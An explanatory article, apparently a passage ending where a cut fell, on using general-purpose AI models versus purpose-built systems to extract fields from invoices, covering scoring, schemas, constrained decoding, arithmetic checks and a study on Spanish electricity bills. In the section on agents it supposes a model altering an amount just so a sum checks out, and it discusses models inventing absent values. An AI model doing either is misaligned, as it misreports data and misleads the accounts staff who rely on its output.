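# General-purpose AI models for business document processing, compared with purpose-built systems

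## Reading business documents by machine, and the two ways to do it

Business document processing turns invoices, receipts, purchase orders and similar documents into records that a company's software can use. Clerks used to do this by typing, and many still do. The main task is field extraction, which means finding values such as the invoice number, date and total in a document and recording each under the right name.

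Companies can automate the reading of business documents in two ways. A purpose-built system is software made for one document task, using either templates and rules or a model trained on labelled examples of that task. A general-purpose model is a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. The ones covered here take in text, page images or both. Advocates of general-purpose models claim that these models cost less and work better on unseen documents.

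### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Google Cloud's *Uptrain a pretrained processor*, a guide to Google's invoice-reading software, includes a short sample invoice. In it, McWilliam Piping bills a customer for nine knuckle couplers at $74.43 each, seven PVC pipes at $15.90 each and seven copper pipes at $91.20 each. The net amount is $1,419.57, tax adds $113.57, and the total is $1,533.14.

Google labels 20 values on this invoice. Eight are header fields, which apply to the invoice as a whole: the supplier's name and address, the invoice number, the due date, the three totals and the currency. The other twelve belong to the three line items, the rows of goods or services billed. Each has a description, a quantity, a unit price and an amount.

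Suppose the invoice is sent to the ride-hailing firm Uber, whose engineers described its process on the company blog. An employee has already raised a purchase order, the record of what the company agreed to buy. The supplier emails the invoice as a PDF, and a ticketing system opens a ticket for it. Software extracts the header fields and line items, checks them against rules and existing databases, and displays them beside the PDF for a person to correct. The approved record then goes into the ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which holds the accounts. After a further approval there, Uber pays the supplier.

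The header fields alone would be enough to pay McWilliam Piping $1,533.14. Checking the bill against the purchase order requires the line items, because someone has to confirm that the company ordered nine couplers and agreed to pay $74.43 for each. A bookkeeper also needs them if couplers and pipes belong to different accounts. Microsoft's *Use financial, ID, and tax models* includes the purchase order number among the common header fields, but Google's list of values for this invoice doesn't contain one, so a clerk would have to find the matching order some other way.

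### Why invoices are hard to read automatically

Suppliers design their own invoices, so layouts vary. *CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017), a study of the invoice reader sold by the software company Tradeshift, uses 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders and assumes that each sender has a different layout. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023), by a team from the document-software company Rossum and several universities, reports 1,152 layouts among 6,680 invoices and similar documents.

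Documents are also spread very unevenly across creditors. In the German receipts collected for *Improving Applicability of Deep Learning based Token Classification models during Training* (Mehra, Prieß and Himstedt, 2025), 12 of 903 creditors supplied more than 100 documents each, and most of the rest supplied one or a few. A person can write rules for twelve layouts, but writing them for the other 891 creditors would probably take more work than the typing it saves.

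Uber receives invoices from thousands of suppliers in more than 25 languages. Some are scans, some contain handwriting, and some run over several pages. Each invoice has 15 to 20 values to capture besides the line items. Scans must first go through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into machine-readable text, and a digit misread during OCR becomes a wrong amount later.

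Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, who work for the extraction vendor LlamaIndex, point out in *ExtractBench* (2026) that a system can read every value in a table correctly and still assemble the wrong rows. It may attach values to the wrong column when a heading is merged, or lose the second half of a table that continues on the next page. One item may also occupy several rows, as Šimsa and colleagues note. Palm and colleagues left line items out of their evaluation and called table extraction a research question in itself.

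Even a clean page contains plausible wrong answers. On one receipt, the model that Mehra and colleagues trained returned the amount before tax, €1,186.20, instead of the gross amount, €1,411.58.

### Scoring the same invoice several ways

A test of extraction software starts with a schema, which lists the name, type and description of each field to extract. The schema for the piping invoice has 21 fields, made up of the 20 values above and a purchase order number, which the buyer would like but the invoice lacks.

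Precision is the share of extracted values that are right. Recall is the share of true values that the system found. With TP for right values returned, FP for wrong values returned and FN for true values missed, the formulas are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two and lies nearer the lower one. A misread value hurts both, since the system has returned something wrong and has also missed the true value. Field accuracy is the share of schema entries that come out right, counting a correct blank as right. Here are three outputs for the same invoice, each with a single fault:

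| Fault | Precision | Recall | F1 | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number 10001 misread as 10007 | 19/20 = 95.0% | 19/20 = 95.0% | 95.0% | 20/21 = 95.2% |
| PVC pipe row left out | 16/16 = 100% | 16/20 = 80.0% | 88.9% | 17/21 = 81.0% |
| Purchase order number invented | 20/21 = 95.2% | 20/20 = 100% | 97.6% | 20/21 = 95.2% |

The missing row is an omission, and the invented number is a hallucination, a value that the document does not contain. The hallucination has the best F1 score of the three outputs and the omission has the worst. An accounts department might well reverse that ranking. It can detect the missing row by adding up the two remaining amounts, which come to $1,308.27, and comparing the total with the net amount of $1,419.57. It can't detect the invented order number this way, and if that number belongs to a real order, the company may book the pipes against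 the wrong purchase.

Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, gave Mistral-small, a fairly small general-purpose model, one worked example and had it extract fields from synthetic Spanish electricity bills. The model achieved 100% recall and 90.3% precision. They attributed the lower precision to values the model supplied for fields absent from the bill.

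Scores from different tests are hard to compare because testers count differently. Uber requires an exact match for an invoice number but accepts a near match for a description. Zhang and colleagues count correctly blank fields as correct when they calculate F1, which would lower the third output in the table from 97.6% to 95.2%. The main scores in the benchmark by Šimsa and colleagues depend on whether the system marked the right place on the page, not on the text it extracted.

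All of these measures count values, so they don't show how many documents a clerk would have to correct. The perfect extraction rate is the share of documents in which every field is right. If a system misreads four of the 200 values on ten invoices like the one above, F1 is 98% regardless of which invoices contain the errors. The perfect extraction rate is 90% if all four errors are on one invoice and 60% if they are on four different invoices.

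Mehra and colleagues measured this gap on real receipts using a metric called Document Integrity Precision. They trained a model to find five fields and tested it on receipts from creditors that also appeared in the training data. F1 ranged from 0.926 to 0.995 depending on the field, but only 79.6% of the receipts had every field right, so a clerk would have to correct about one in five. Faulty reference labels for the net amount probably lowered both figures somewhat, and the researchers did not check the rate against correction work in a company.

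The straight-through rate is the share of documents that a company processes without a person looking at them. It depends on both the software and how much risk the company accepts, because the company decides which outputs can skip review. If the software reads six of ten invoices perfectly and the company lets seven skip review, the straight-through rate is 70% and at least one wrong record reaches the accounts.

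### Purpose-built systems and the new layout

Template systems need a person to set up each layout. In DocuWare's Intellix, someone marks the fields on a sample of the layout, and the software stores their positions and nearby keywords. When an invoice arrives, the software identifies its layout, for instance from the sender's address, and looks for each value where it was in the sample. smartFIX uses hand-configured rules for each layout. *CUTIE* (2019), a paper on a later extraction model, criticises such systems for depending on predefined rules. Robotic process automation, in which software bots carry out a clerk's routine steps, has the same weakness. It worked for Uber while there were few formats, but someone had to set new rules by hand for each new one.

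Statistical classifiers replaced the rules. Palm and colleagues describe a system that splits an invoice into runs of up to four words and computes features for each run, such as its position, its neighbours and whether it parses as a date or an amount. A trained classifier then estimates how likely each run is to be the invoice number, the total or another field. The last step selects a run for each field, favouring totals that add up. The training data came from users' ordinary corrections. New layouts need no setup, but the system is less accurate on them. The better classifier, a recurrent neural network, had an average F1 over eight header fields of 0.891 on layouts from the training data and 0.840 on new ones. A simpler logistic regression fell from 0.887 to 0.788.

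Layout-aware transformers came next. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models, and it interprets each word in the context of all the others. In *LayoutLM*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) added each word's coordinates on the page and, optionally, an image of the word. They reasoned that the value for a label such as "Passport ID:" is usually to its right or below it. LayoutLM first learned to predict hidden words in 11 million scanned pages, and then trained on labelled examples of a particular task, which in one test were 626 receipts. It still relies on OCR for the words and their positions, and on having seen similar documents. The receipt model of Mehra and colleagues was a LayoutLM. When they tested a version of it on creditors missing from its training data, F1 for the creditor's name dropped from 0.976 to 0.617, and the share of fully correct receipts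 dropped from 79.6% to 22.5%. The obvious remedy is to label receipts from the new creditors and train the model again.

Image-to-text models don't use OCR. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called Donut, partly because OCR mistakes carry over into every later step. One half of Donut converts the page image into numbers, and the other half writes out the fields and their values as text that software can load directly. Donut has no layout rules to maintain, but teaching it a new kind of document takes labelled pages. The training sets in the paper's extraction experiments ran from 800 receipts to 40,000.

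The vendor of a ready-made cloud parser has already done the labelling and training. Microsoft's *Document Intelligence invoice model* accepts phone photos, scans and PDFs in 27 languages and returns header fields and line items. A customer can send it an unfamiliar layout straight away. If the results are poor, or the customer needs a field the parser lacks, the customer has to label some documents. Google Cloud requires at least 10 labelled documents for training its Invoice Parser and 10 for testing, with 10 instances of each field in each set, and recommends 50.

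### What a general-purpose model changes

With a general-purpose model, the user describes the task, so the model does not have to learn it from labelled examples. Most of the description is in the schema, where the entry for the due date might read "the date by which the supplier expects payment; leave blank if the invoice gives none". The user adds a field by writing another sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such schema covers invoices from every vendor, however different they look.

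Google Cloud's *Custom extractor with generative AI* shows the difference in effort. A user can start with a schema and no worked examples (zero-shot use), which Google rates as medium accuracy. Google raises the rating to medium-high with five to ten examples (few-shot use), and to high with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task. Even in zero-shot use, the user still needs labelled test documents to measure the extractor's accuracy.

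The errors also differ. The classifiers and LayoutLM choose among words on the page, so their typical mistake is to choose the wrong one. A general-purpose model writes its answer piece by piece, as Donut does, so it can produce a value that appears nowhere in the document. Sometimes the user wants this. In its guidance on choosing between its tools, Microsoft gives the example of working out a contract's end date from its start date and duration. But the model can also invent a value, such as a purchase order number.

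Many products now combine the two approaches. Google's custom extractor runs on the company's general-purpose Gemini models and belongs to the same Document AI service as the Invoice Parser. Microsoft's *Build smarter document workflows* (2026) describes Content Understanding, a service that combines the older Document Intelligence technology with large language models, including GPT-5.2. Uber runs OCR before its language model and applies business rules afterwards.

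Microsoft's quick-reference guide lists invoices among standard forms and recommends the purpose-built invoice model for them, but it later recommends the analyzer that runs on a language model for invoices from many vendors in inconsistent formats. A software vendor's accuracy figure for a product that combines OCR, a model and rules seldom shows how much each contributed.

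## How a general model is fitted to one kind of document

Developers usually fit a general-purpose model to invoices by writing software around it and leaving the model itself unchanged. The software prepares the pages, sends them to the model with instructions and a schema, and tests the values the model returns. The McWilliam Piping invoice, scanned and attached to an email, can illustrate each step.

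### Preparing the pages

The software first has to work out which pages make up one invoice, because suppliers may bundle several into one PDF. Mirek Riedewald describes this problem in *Inside the Noise* (2026), a post on invoice coding, the job of assigning each charge to a supplier, a property and an account in the company's books. Riedewald is a computer scientist at Northeastern University and also works with PredictAP, which sells invoice-coding software. Software often can't classify a page in isolation, because the second half of a table makes little sense without the first. The covering email may name the property for invoice A, but that property may be wrong for invoice B in the same file.

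A model may also stop partway through a long invoice. This happened with an invoice reader that Kumar (2024) built during an internship at the software company Mercoa and describes in *Launching invoice OCR in three days with type-safe LLM calls*. More forceful instructions produced another 20 to 30 line items but never the whole document. Kumar fixed this by sending each page in a separate request, and because the requests ran at the same time, the answer also came back sooner. A developer who splits invoices this way has to handle tables that cross pages, for instance by repeating the column headings in each request.

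### Image, text or both

The developer can send the model the page image, the text from OCR, or both. The text may be plain or in Markdown, a notation that marks headings and table cells, which keeps each amount in its row. An image keeps visual cues that OCR may lose. In one of Riedewald's examples, a table lists a worker's hours on the rows below the worker's name, and a reader needs the indentation and bold type to see whose hours they are. OCR can also garble the rows, turning "5.0 @50" into "SO OSO".

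In *Document intelligence evolved*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, compares the options by testing two of its own models on 1,960 one-page invoices with 49 layouts. Input length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes and its vendor charges for.

| Model | Input | F1 | Input tokens per page | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | Image | 0.880 | 3,773 | 4.6 |
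| Nova Lite | Text | 0.922 | 2,340 | 3.1 |
| Nova Lite | Both | 0.902 | 4,090 | 4.8 |
| Nova Pro | Image | 0.932 | 3,773 | 11.0 |
| Nova Pro | Text | 0.978 | 2,340 | 5.2 |
| Nova Pro | Both | 0.979 | 4,090 | 11.1 |

Both models scored lowest when given only the image. Adding the image to the text increased the input by 75%, but it lowered the score of Nova Lite, the smaller model, and barely changed Nova Pro's. The test covered only two models from one vendor in 2025, so it isn't conclusive, and the image would probably be more useful for phone photos or handwritten notes. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues at La Rochelle University and the software company Shift Technology also considered OCR software better at reading documents than models that work from images (*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, 2025).

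Suppose the developer sends both for the piping invoice. The scan is poor, and OCR has misread the $638.40 for the copper pipes as $688.40.

### Writing the schema and the prompt

Here is a shortened schema for the invoice in JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data. JSON is a text format of named values that most business software can load.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
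    "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
    "purchase_order_number": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "The buyer's order number. Null if the invoice has none."
    },
    "line_items": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "description": {"type": "string"},
          "quantity": {"type": "number"},
          "unit_price": {"type": "number"},
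          "amount": {"type": "number"}
        },
        "required": ["description", "quantity", "unit_price", "amount"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "net_amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Total before tax."},
    "tax_amount": {"type": "number"},
    "total_amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to pay, including tax."}
  },
  "required": ["invoice_number", "purchase_order_number", "line_items",
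               "net_amount", "tax_amount", "total_amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The descriptions distinguish fields that a model could confuse, such as the amounts before and after tax, which Mehra and colleagues' receipt model mixed up. Kumar found that descriptions helped every model tested. Very short field names worked only with the stronger models, and GPT-4o mini put values under the wrong names.

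The purchase order number may be null, which is JSON's value for an empty field. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, requires every field to be present in the output, so a blank field is returned as null. Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude, *Structured outputs*, allows at most 16 fields with alternative types, such as "string or null", in one request. A schema for the 15 to 20 header values that Uber captures could exceed that limit if every value could be null.

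Developers also have to decide whether the model should return amounts as numbers or strings. The schema above asks for numbers, so the model has to convert whatever the invoice shows. At Kumar's employer, a European invoice arrived with commas for decimal points. GPT-4o copied the commas, and the software that read its output broke. Hemmer and colleagues have the model return every amount as a string and convert it afterwards with ordinary code, but they still list mixed-up periods and commas as the most common reason documents fail their arithmetic checks.

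The prompt can then be short:

```text
Fill in the schema from the supplier invoice below.
Use only what the invoice shows. Do not calculate missing amounts.
Write amounts with a decimal point and no thousands separator.
If the invoice has no value for a field that allows null, return null.

[OCR text of the page]
[page image]
```

A developer can add worked examples, each pairing another invoice with its correct JSON. In experiments, such examples have improved accuracy. An example with no purchase order number would show the model what to do when that field is blank. Based on AWS's averages for text input and output, one example could add as many as about 2,650 tokens to every request, more than doubling the input.

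The model returns this:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "10001",
  "purchase_order_number": null,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Knuckle coupler", "quantity": 9, "unit_price": 74.43, "amount": 669.87},
    {"description": "PVC pipe", "quantity": 7, "unit_price": 15.90, "amount": 111.30},
    {"description": "Copper pipe", "quantity": 7, "unit_price": 91.20, "amount": 688.40}
  ],
  "net_amount": 1419.57,
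  "tax_amount": 113.57,
  "total_amount": 1533.14
}
```

### How constrained decoding forces valid output

Early users of general-purpose models could not rely on getting well-formed JSON. Mercoa's developers spent six months on code to repair the output, which sometimes contained "description" where their software expected "des". Constrained decoding removes most of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer output that follows a supplied schema. Google's feature, for its Gemini models, is called *Structured outputs*.

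A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains what constrained decoding adds:

1. Before the model starts writing, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which strings are valid.
2. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
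3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks from the rest.

Suppose the model has just written the field name "quantity" for the copper pipes and a colon, after which the schema requires a number. The model assigns a probability of 60% to a quotation mark, which would begin a string, 38% to the digit 7 and 2% to the digit 1. The software rules out the quotation mark and rescales the other two, so 7 now has a probability of 0.38 / 0.40 = 95% and 1 has 5%. In general, if *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t* and *V* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of each token in *V* is *p(t)* divided by the sum of *p* over *V*. All other tokens have a new probability of zero.

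With constrained decoding, the output will load as JSON, with every required field present, no extra fields and the right type of value in each, unless the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, for example halfway through a long table. OpenAI reported that a GPT-4o model trained to follow schemas scored 93% on the company's own test, and 100% with constrained decoding added. Anthropic does not enforce minimum and maximum values during decoding, so a developer who wants to reject negative quantities has to test for them afterwards. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, warns that failures become rarer but "more catastrophic", because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

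None of this ensures that the values are correct. The grammar accepts both 688.40 and 638.40. If an invoice gives its date as 5-3-2026, a schema can force the output into year-month-day order, but both 2026-03-05 and 2026-05-03 fit that format. A badly written schema can also make errors more likely. If the purchase order number had to be a string, the model could not return null for the piping invoice and would have to write an empty string or an order number that doesn't exist.

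Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small open models on 14 purpose-written tasks and measured form and content separately. Without constraints, four of the models broke the schema on 7% to 21% of tasks. With constraints, none did. On a receipt, two models had written prices as text, "4.98" in quotation marks, and the constraint turned these into correct numbers. Constraints could not help when a model had misunderstood the task. When asked for a web search and an email, the smallest model kept returning only the search, which the schema allowed.

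Constraints can also make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports a test in which small models had to answer in the required format without first working through the problem. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In *The Format Tax* (2026), much of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format in the prompt, before constrained decoding was added. Six open models answered 61.5% of reasoning questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format, and 55.7% with constrained decoding as well.

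Letting a model reason before its output is constrained seems to matter. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models worked through a word puzzle in ordinary prose before giving the answer in JSON. Constraining only the last step raised accuracy for all six by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, although for five of them the gain was smaller than the reported spread. Anthropic also applies its grammar only to the final output and leaves the model's reasoning unconstrained. All three studies used puzzles and reasoning questions, so they are weak evidence about copying an invoice number. They are more relevant to fields the model has to work out, such as a due date that depends on payment terms.

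### Checking the values

Hemmer and colleagues check each output in three stages. The first checks whether the output fits the schema. The second checks whether every extracted value appears word for word in the OCR text, which catches many hallucinations. An invented purchase order number would fail this check unless the model had copied another number from the page. But the misread 688.40 passes because the OCR text contains that error. If the model had read the correct 638.40 from the image, the check would have rejected it. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it minor because OCR makes few errors on such documents.

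The third stage is arithmetic. For the piping invoice, the software can test the following:

- copper pipe row: 7 × 91.20 = 638.40, but the model returned 688.40
- sum of the rows: 669.87 + 111.30 + 688.40 = 1,469.57, but the net amount is 1,419.57
- net amount plus tax: 1,419.57 + 113.57 = 1,533.14, which matches the total

The line items exceed the net amount by $50. Since the net amount agrees with the tax and the total, the error is probably in a row, and the first calculation shows which one. If OCR had misread the unit price instead, the copper pipe row would have failed, but the net amount and tax would still have added up to the total.

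Such checks need some tolerance for rounding, and Hemmer and colleagues allow 0.5%, which is about $7.10 on a net amount of $1,419.57. If the model extracted the total for the PVC pipes as $117.30 instead of $111.30, the sum would pass, and only the calculation for that row (7 × 15.90) would reveal the error. Their software also skips an equation if one of its values is still missing after it has inferred what it can, so a missing value can prevent it from detecting an error in another value.

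Correct values can also break the rules. Hemmer and colleagues relabelled two public datasets of receipts by hand, and 3.5% of the documents in one and 4.5% in the other still broke at least one rule. They attribute this to mixed-up commas and periods, discounts that their schema could not represent, cropped or faded pages, and receipts whose own arithmetic is wrong. At those rates, a clerk who inspected every failure would have to check about one in 25 documents even if the extraction were perfect.

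Arithmetic can't test an invoice number or a supplier's name, so the software has to search the company's records. It can check whether the supplier exists, whether the purchase order belongs to that supplier and whether the company has already paid an invoice with the same number. Riedewald gives a case where these checks are not enough. A supplier bills a customer on February 1. On March 1 it sends a second invoice that repeats the unpaid February charges, and the customer pays the first one on March 2. A clerk who enters the second invoice on March 15 will pay for February twice, even if every field is read correctly, unless someone compares the invoice with the payment history.

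### Review and export

The software now has to decide whether to send the record to a clerk. It should do so if a check has failed, as with the copper pipes, or if confidence is low. In *Learning from Accountants* (2026), Riedewald recommends a confidence score for every field, so that the reviewer can go straight to the doubtful ones. He cautions that a score can be right on average and wrong for a particular invoice. A score of 90% should mean that nine out of ten comparable predictions are correct, but invoices differ in so many ways that nobody can say which ones are comparable.

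Reviewers also work faster if the software highlights where each value came from, a practice called grounding. Anthropic's API can attach citations to an answer, but it rejects requests for both citations and output in a fixed schema. A developer can work around this by adding a field to the schema for the exact text behind each value and searching for that text on the page.

The clerk changes 688.40 to 638.40 and approves the record. Export code then copies the values into the matching fields of the ERP system. The correction is worth keeping because it pairs a real page with the right answer. Riedewald suggests also learning from weaker signals, such as how long a clerk spends on a field. He notes that a system will copy clerks' mistakes if it learns too quickly, and that clerks will have to correct the same error repeatedly if it learns too slowly.

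### Heavier adaptations and the data they need

If the basic pipeline is not accurate enough or costs too much to run, developers have several further options, which Riedewald orders roughly by effort in *Context Matters* (2026).

Retrieval is the lightest method. When an invoice arrives, the software searches the company's approved invoices for similar ones and adds them to the prompt with their final records. The finance-software company Ramp uses customers' past bills this way. The model stays the same, so a correction made one day can be used the next. Retrieval needs an archive of correctly processed invoices, and it offers little help with a supplier whose invoices resemble nothing in the archive. The search must also compare the right features. Last month's invoice from McWilliam Piping would confirm the supplier's code, but if it was for tools and the new one is for pipes, it could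 point to the wrong account.

Fine-tuning needs many documents, each paired with its correct record. A company can take these pairs from its archive if the records are accurate. Riedewald warns that too much fine-tuning can damage the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning is also slow and expensive to repeat when the company's practices change.

Low-rank adapters make fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix *W*. With a low-rank adapter, the developer freezes *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

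W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses a small *r*, known as the rank, and then trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.4% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers means training about 4.2 million numbers, which is 0.06% of the total in a model with 7 billion parameters.

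*B* usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. At two bytes per number, the adapter in this example takes up about 8 megabytes, small enough for a software vendor to keep a separate one for each customer. The method saves memory and storage, but it still needs correct examples, because the adapted model can learn any mistakes in them.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, mainly to make processing faster and cheaper. It needs many documents but few human labels. Hemmer and colleagues designed their three checks for this use. A large model processes invoices, the checks remove suspicious outputs, and the rest become training data for the small model. Any errors the checks miss also end up in the training data. For example, a wrong due date would pass all three checks if that date appeared elsewhere on the page.

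An agent is a model that can call other software and decide on its next step from the results. Riedewald's example has access to past invoices, a supplier database, a customer's tax rules and a calculator. With the piping invoice, an agent could find the $50 gap, enlarge the copper pipe row, read it again and return 638.40. It would need access to the company's systems but no training examples, and each extra reading would take more time and tokens. The model might also change a number just to make the sum come out, for instance by raising the net amount to $1,469.57. The surrounding software should therefore run every check again after a correction. In this case, the new net amount plus tax would come to $1,583.14, which does not match the total.

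### Account codes and cost splits

Some of what a company needs to record is not on the invoice. In *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), Riedewald distinguishes "OCR fields", such as the date and the supplier's name, from "prediction fields", such as the customer's internal code for the supplier, the code for a property and the account to charge. A supplier such as McWilliam Piping doesn't know how its customer organises its accounts, so it can't put an account code on the invoice, and even a system that read the invoice perfectly would not find one there.

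Company policy decides these fields. One customer may never pay late fees, while another makes exceptions. A contractor may charge $1,000 for work at two properties without saying how much belongs to each, and the split may have been given in an email or a phone call. Other fields can be copied from some invoices but not from others. The due date may be on the invoice, or the clerk may have to work it out from the contract, and some companies replace the supplier's invoice number with their own.

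Past records help only in part. Riedewald imagines an invoice for tea, cookies and plates at $10 each, which a clerk has coded as $20 to account A1 and $10 to account A2. Any of the three items could be the one in A2. This is less of a problem when the amounts differ. If a clerk had split the piping invoice into $669.87 and $749.70, software could work out that the couplers went to one account and both kinds of pipe to the other, but not why. The company may keep a separate account for pipes, or the pipes may have gone to a different building. Clerks also code similar invoices differently, so even a large archive can contain contradictory examples.

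Riedewald has a commercial interest in this argument. On the *Opinion Corner* page that introduces the posts, he discloses that he has worked with PredictAP since the summer of 2021 and spent a sabbatical year on its engineering team. He gives no financial terms there, but he calls the work a consulting engagement in *Depth Over Breadth* (2026). PredictAP lists him as a member of its data science team and, in a blog post (2026), credits him with bringing research methods and rigorous model evaluation to its product. The posts praise the company by name, and *More Than Meets the Eye* ends by advising buyers to ask vendors how they predict account and property codes, which is what PredictAP sells.

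Anyone can check his central point by looking at an invoice and seeing that the account code is missing. The posts contain examples of the difficulty but no controlled measurements, so they don't establish how much his remedy helps. PredictAP says the in-house tool it grew from raised accuracy to over 90%, but doesn't explain on the same page how it measured accuracy.

The argument also doesn't show that general-purpose models are the wrong choice. Riedewald recommends building on them, because a model trained only on invoices lacks ordinary knowledge of the world. If its examples show a company charging apples and pears to one account, it may still fail to assign grapes to that account. To supply account codes, a general-purpose model needs the company's account list, rules and past decisions, and so does a purpose-built reader that extracts only printed fields. A fair comparison would give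 both systems the same records and score account codes separately from the values on the page.

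## Controlled experiments on layouts the system has not seen

A company that starts buying from a new supplier usually receives invoices in a new layout. Researchers can simulate this by training a system on some layouts and testing it on others. A general-purpose model needs no training for the task, so researchers instead keep the test layouts out of the worked examples in its prompt.

### Two general-purpose models on Spanish electricity bills

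Gómez and Sánchez, of the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, tested two models this way in a study published in April 2026. They used IDSEM, a public collection of 75,000 synthetic electricity invoices. Its creators based the layouts on real bills from companies such as Iberdrola and Endesa, and used software to fill in random but realistic values. Gómez and Sánchez took 400 invoices from each of six layouts, 2,400 in all. Each layout has between 51 and 75 fields to extract, far more than the piping invoice has.

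The researchers converted each PDF to Markdown and gave the text to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2024, and to Mistral-small, which has 24 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune either model. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the differences between prompts are more useful.

The study first varied Gemini's sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses each token. Across 19 combinations, zero-shot F1 ranged only from 77.99% to 78.57%, a difference of less than half a field per invoice. Some of that difference may be noise, since the paper elsewhere gives 78.39% for the same setting that scored 77.99%.

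Changing the prompt made far more difference. In this table, P is precision and R is recall, and all figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Layouts tested | Gemini P | Gemini R | Gemini F1 | Mistral P | Mistral R | Mistral F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1–6 | 81.27 | 75.71 | 78.39 | 76.59 | 90.39 | 82.92 |
| One example, values marked in the text | 2–6 | 92.44 | 87.88 | 90.10 | 90.31 | 100.00 | 94.91 |
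| One example, values unmarked | 2–6 | 91.81 | 87.30 | 89.50 | 89.55 | 99.98 | 94.48 |
| Three examples, from layouts 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 96.18 | 99.09 | 97.61 | 92.61 | 99.88 | 96.11 |
| Three examples, from layouts 1, 2 and 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 95.24 | 98.72 | 96.95 | 91.50 | 99.75 | 95.45 |
| One field at a time | 3–6 | 94.45 | 96.51 | 95.47 | 92.55 | 98.14 | 95.26 |

Gemini's F1 rose from 78.39% to 97.61% when it was given three examples, none of which shared a layout with the test invoices. The two scores cover different layouts, so the 19-point gain doesn't exactly measure the examples' effect. But easier invoices probably don't explain the gain, because the three layouts tested with examples included number 5, where Gemini's zero-shot precision was lowest, and left out number 1, where it was highest.

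The fifth row is a harder test of transfer because layouts 1, 2 and 4 put most of their contents in tables, while layouts 3, 5 and 6 spread them over columns. Gemini still reached 96.95%. Asking for one field at a time took 83 requests per invoice and gave a lower F1 than providing three examples did.

The examples probably helped by showing the dataset's conventions. IDSEM has separate fields for the customer's name on the covering letter and in the contract, and it treats a date in long, short and dotted formats as three different fields. A completed record shows which of these fields to fill more directly than a description can. Gemini's recall rose more than its precision, which suggests that without examples it had left many fields blank.

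Layout still affected precision. The conversion to Markdown preserved the tables in layout 1 but not the dense columns in layout 5. Gemini's zero-shot precision was 86.91% on layout 1 and 77.67% on layout 5, while Mistral-small's fell from 82.98% to 68.70%. The researchers acknowledge that their text-only method discards visual information, which a model working from page images might have used.

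### Why Mistral-small had high recall and more wrong values

With every prompt, Mistral-small had higher recall than Gemini but lower precision. Gómez and Sánchez attribute the lower precision to invented values, which can't lower recall because there was no true value to miss. Gemini more often leaves a field blank, and they suspect that smaller models are worse at leaving a field blank when there is little evidence for a value.

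The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. The study classifies each field as right, wrong, correctly blank or wrongly blank, so a misread value seems to count as wrong but not also as missed, unlike in the scoring of the piping invoice. A model that fills in every field would then get 100% recall, however many values it misreads.

If so, the scores with one marked example imply that, on an invoice with 60 values, Gemini would get about 49 right and 4 wrong, and leave 7 blank. Mistral-small would get about 54 right and 6 wrong, and leave none blank. Mistral-small would get more values right, but a clerk can see a blank at a glance and has to compare a wrong value with the page to notice it.

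It is also unclear how many of the wrong values were invented. The researchers scored only the fields that appear in each layout, so the scores should exclude many of the inventions they describe. They plan a further analysis to separate hallucinations from formatting errors and confusions between fields.

### The comparison with an earlier classifier

Gómez and Sánchez compare their results with those in *A Bag-of-Words Approach for Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices* (Sánchez and Cuervo-Londoño, 2024). Sánchez worked on both studies. The earlier one trained a support vector machine, a long-established kind of classifier that learns boundaries between classes from labelled examples. The classifier moves through the text of an invoice in windows of eleven words and labels the middle word, using the nearby words and simple features such as whether a word looks like a date or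 has a euro sign. The training set had 50 invoices for each of the six layouts.

The 2026 paper reports that the classifier's precision was 91.86% on known layouts and 67.20% on an unseen one. Gemini reached 95.24% and Mistral-small 91.50% on layouts that were not among their examples. The comparison has several weaknesses.

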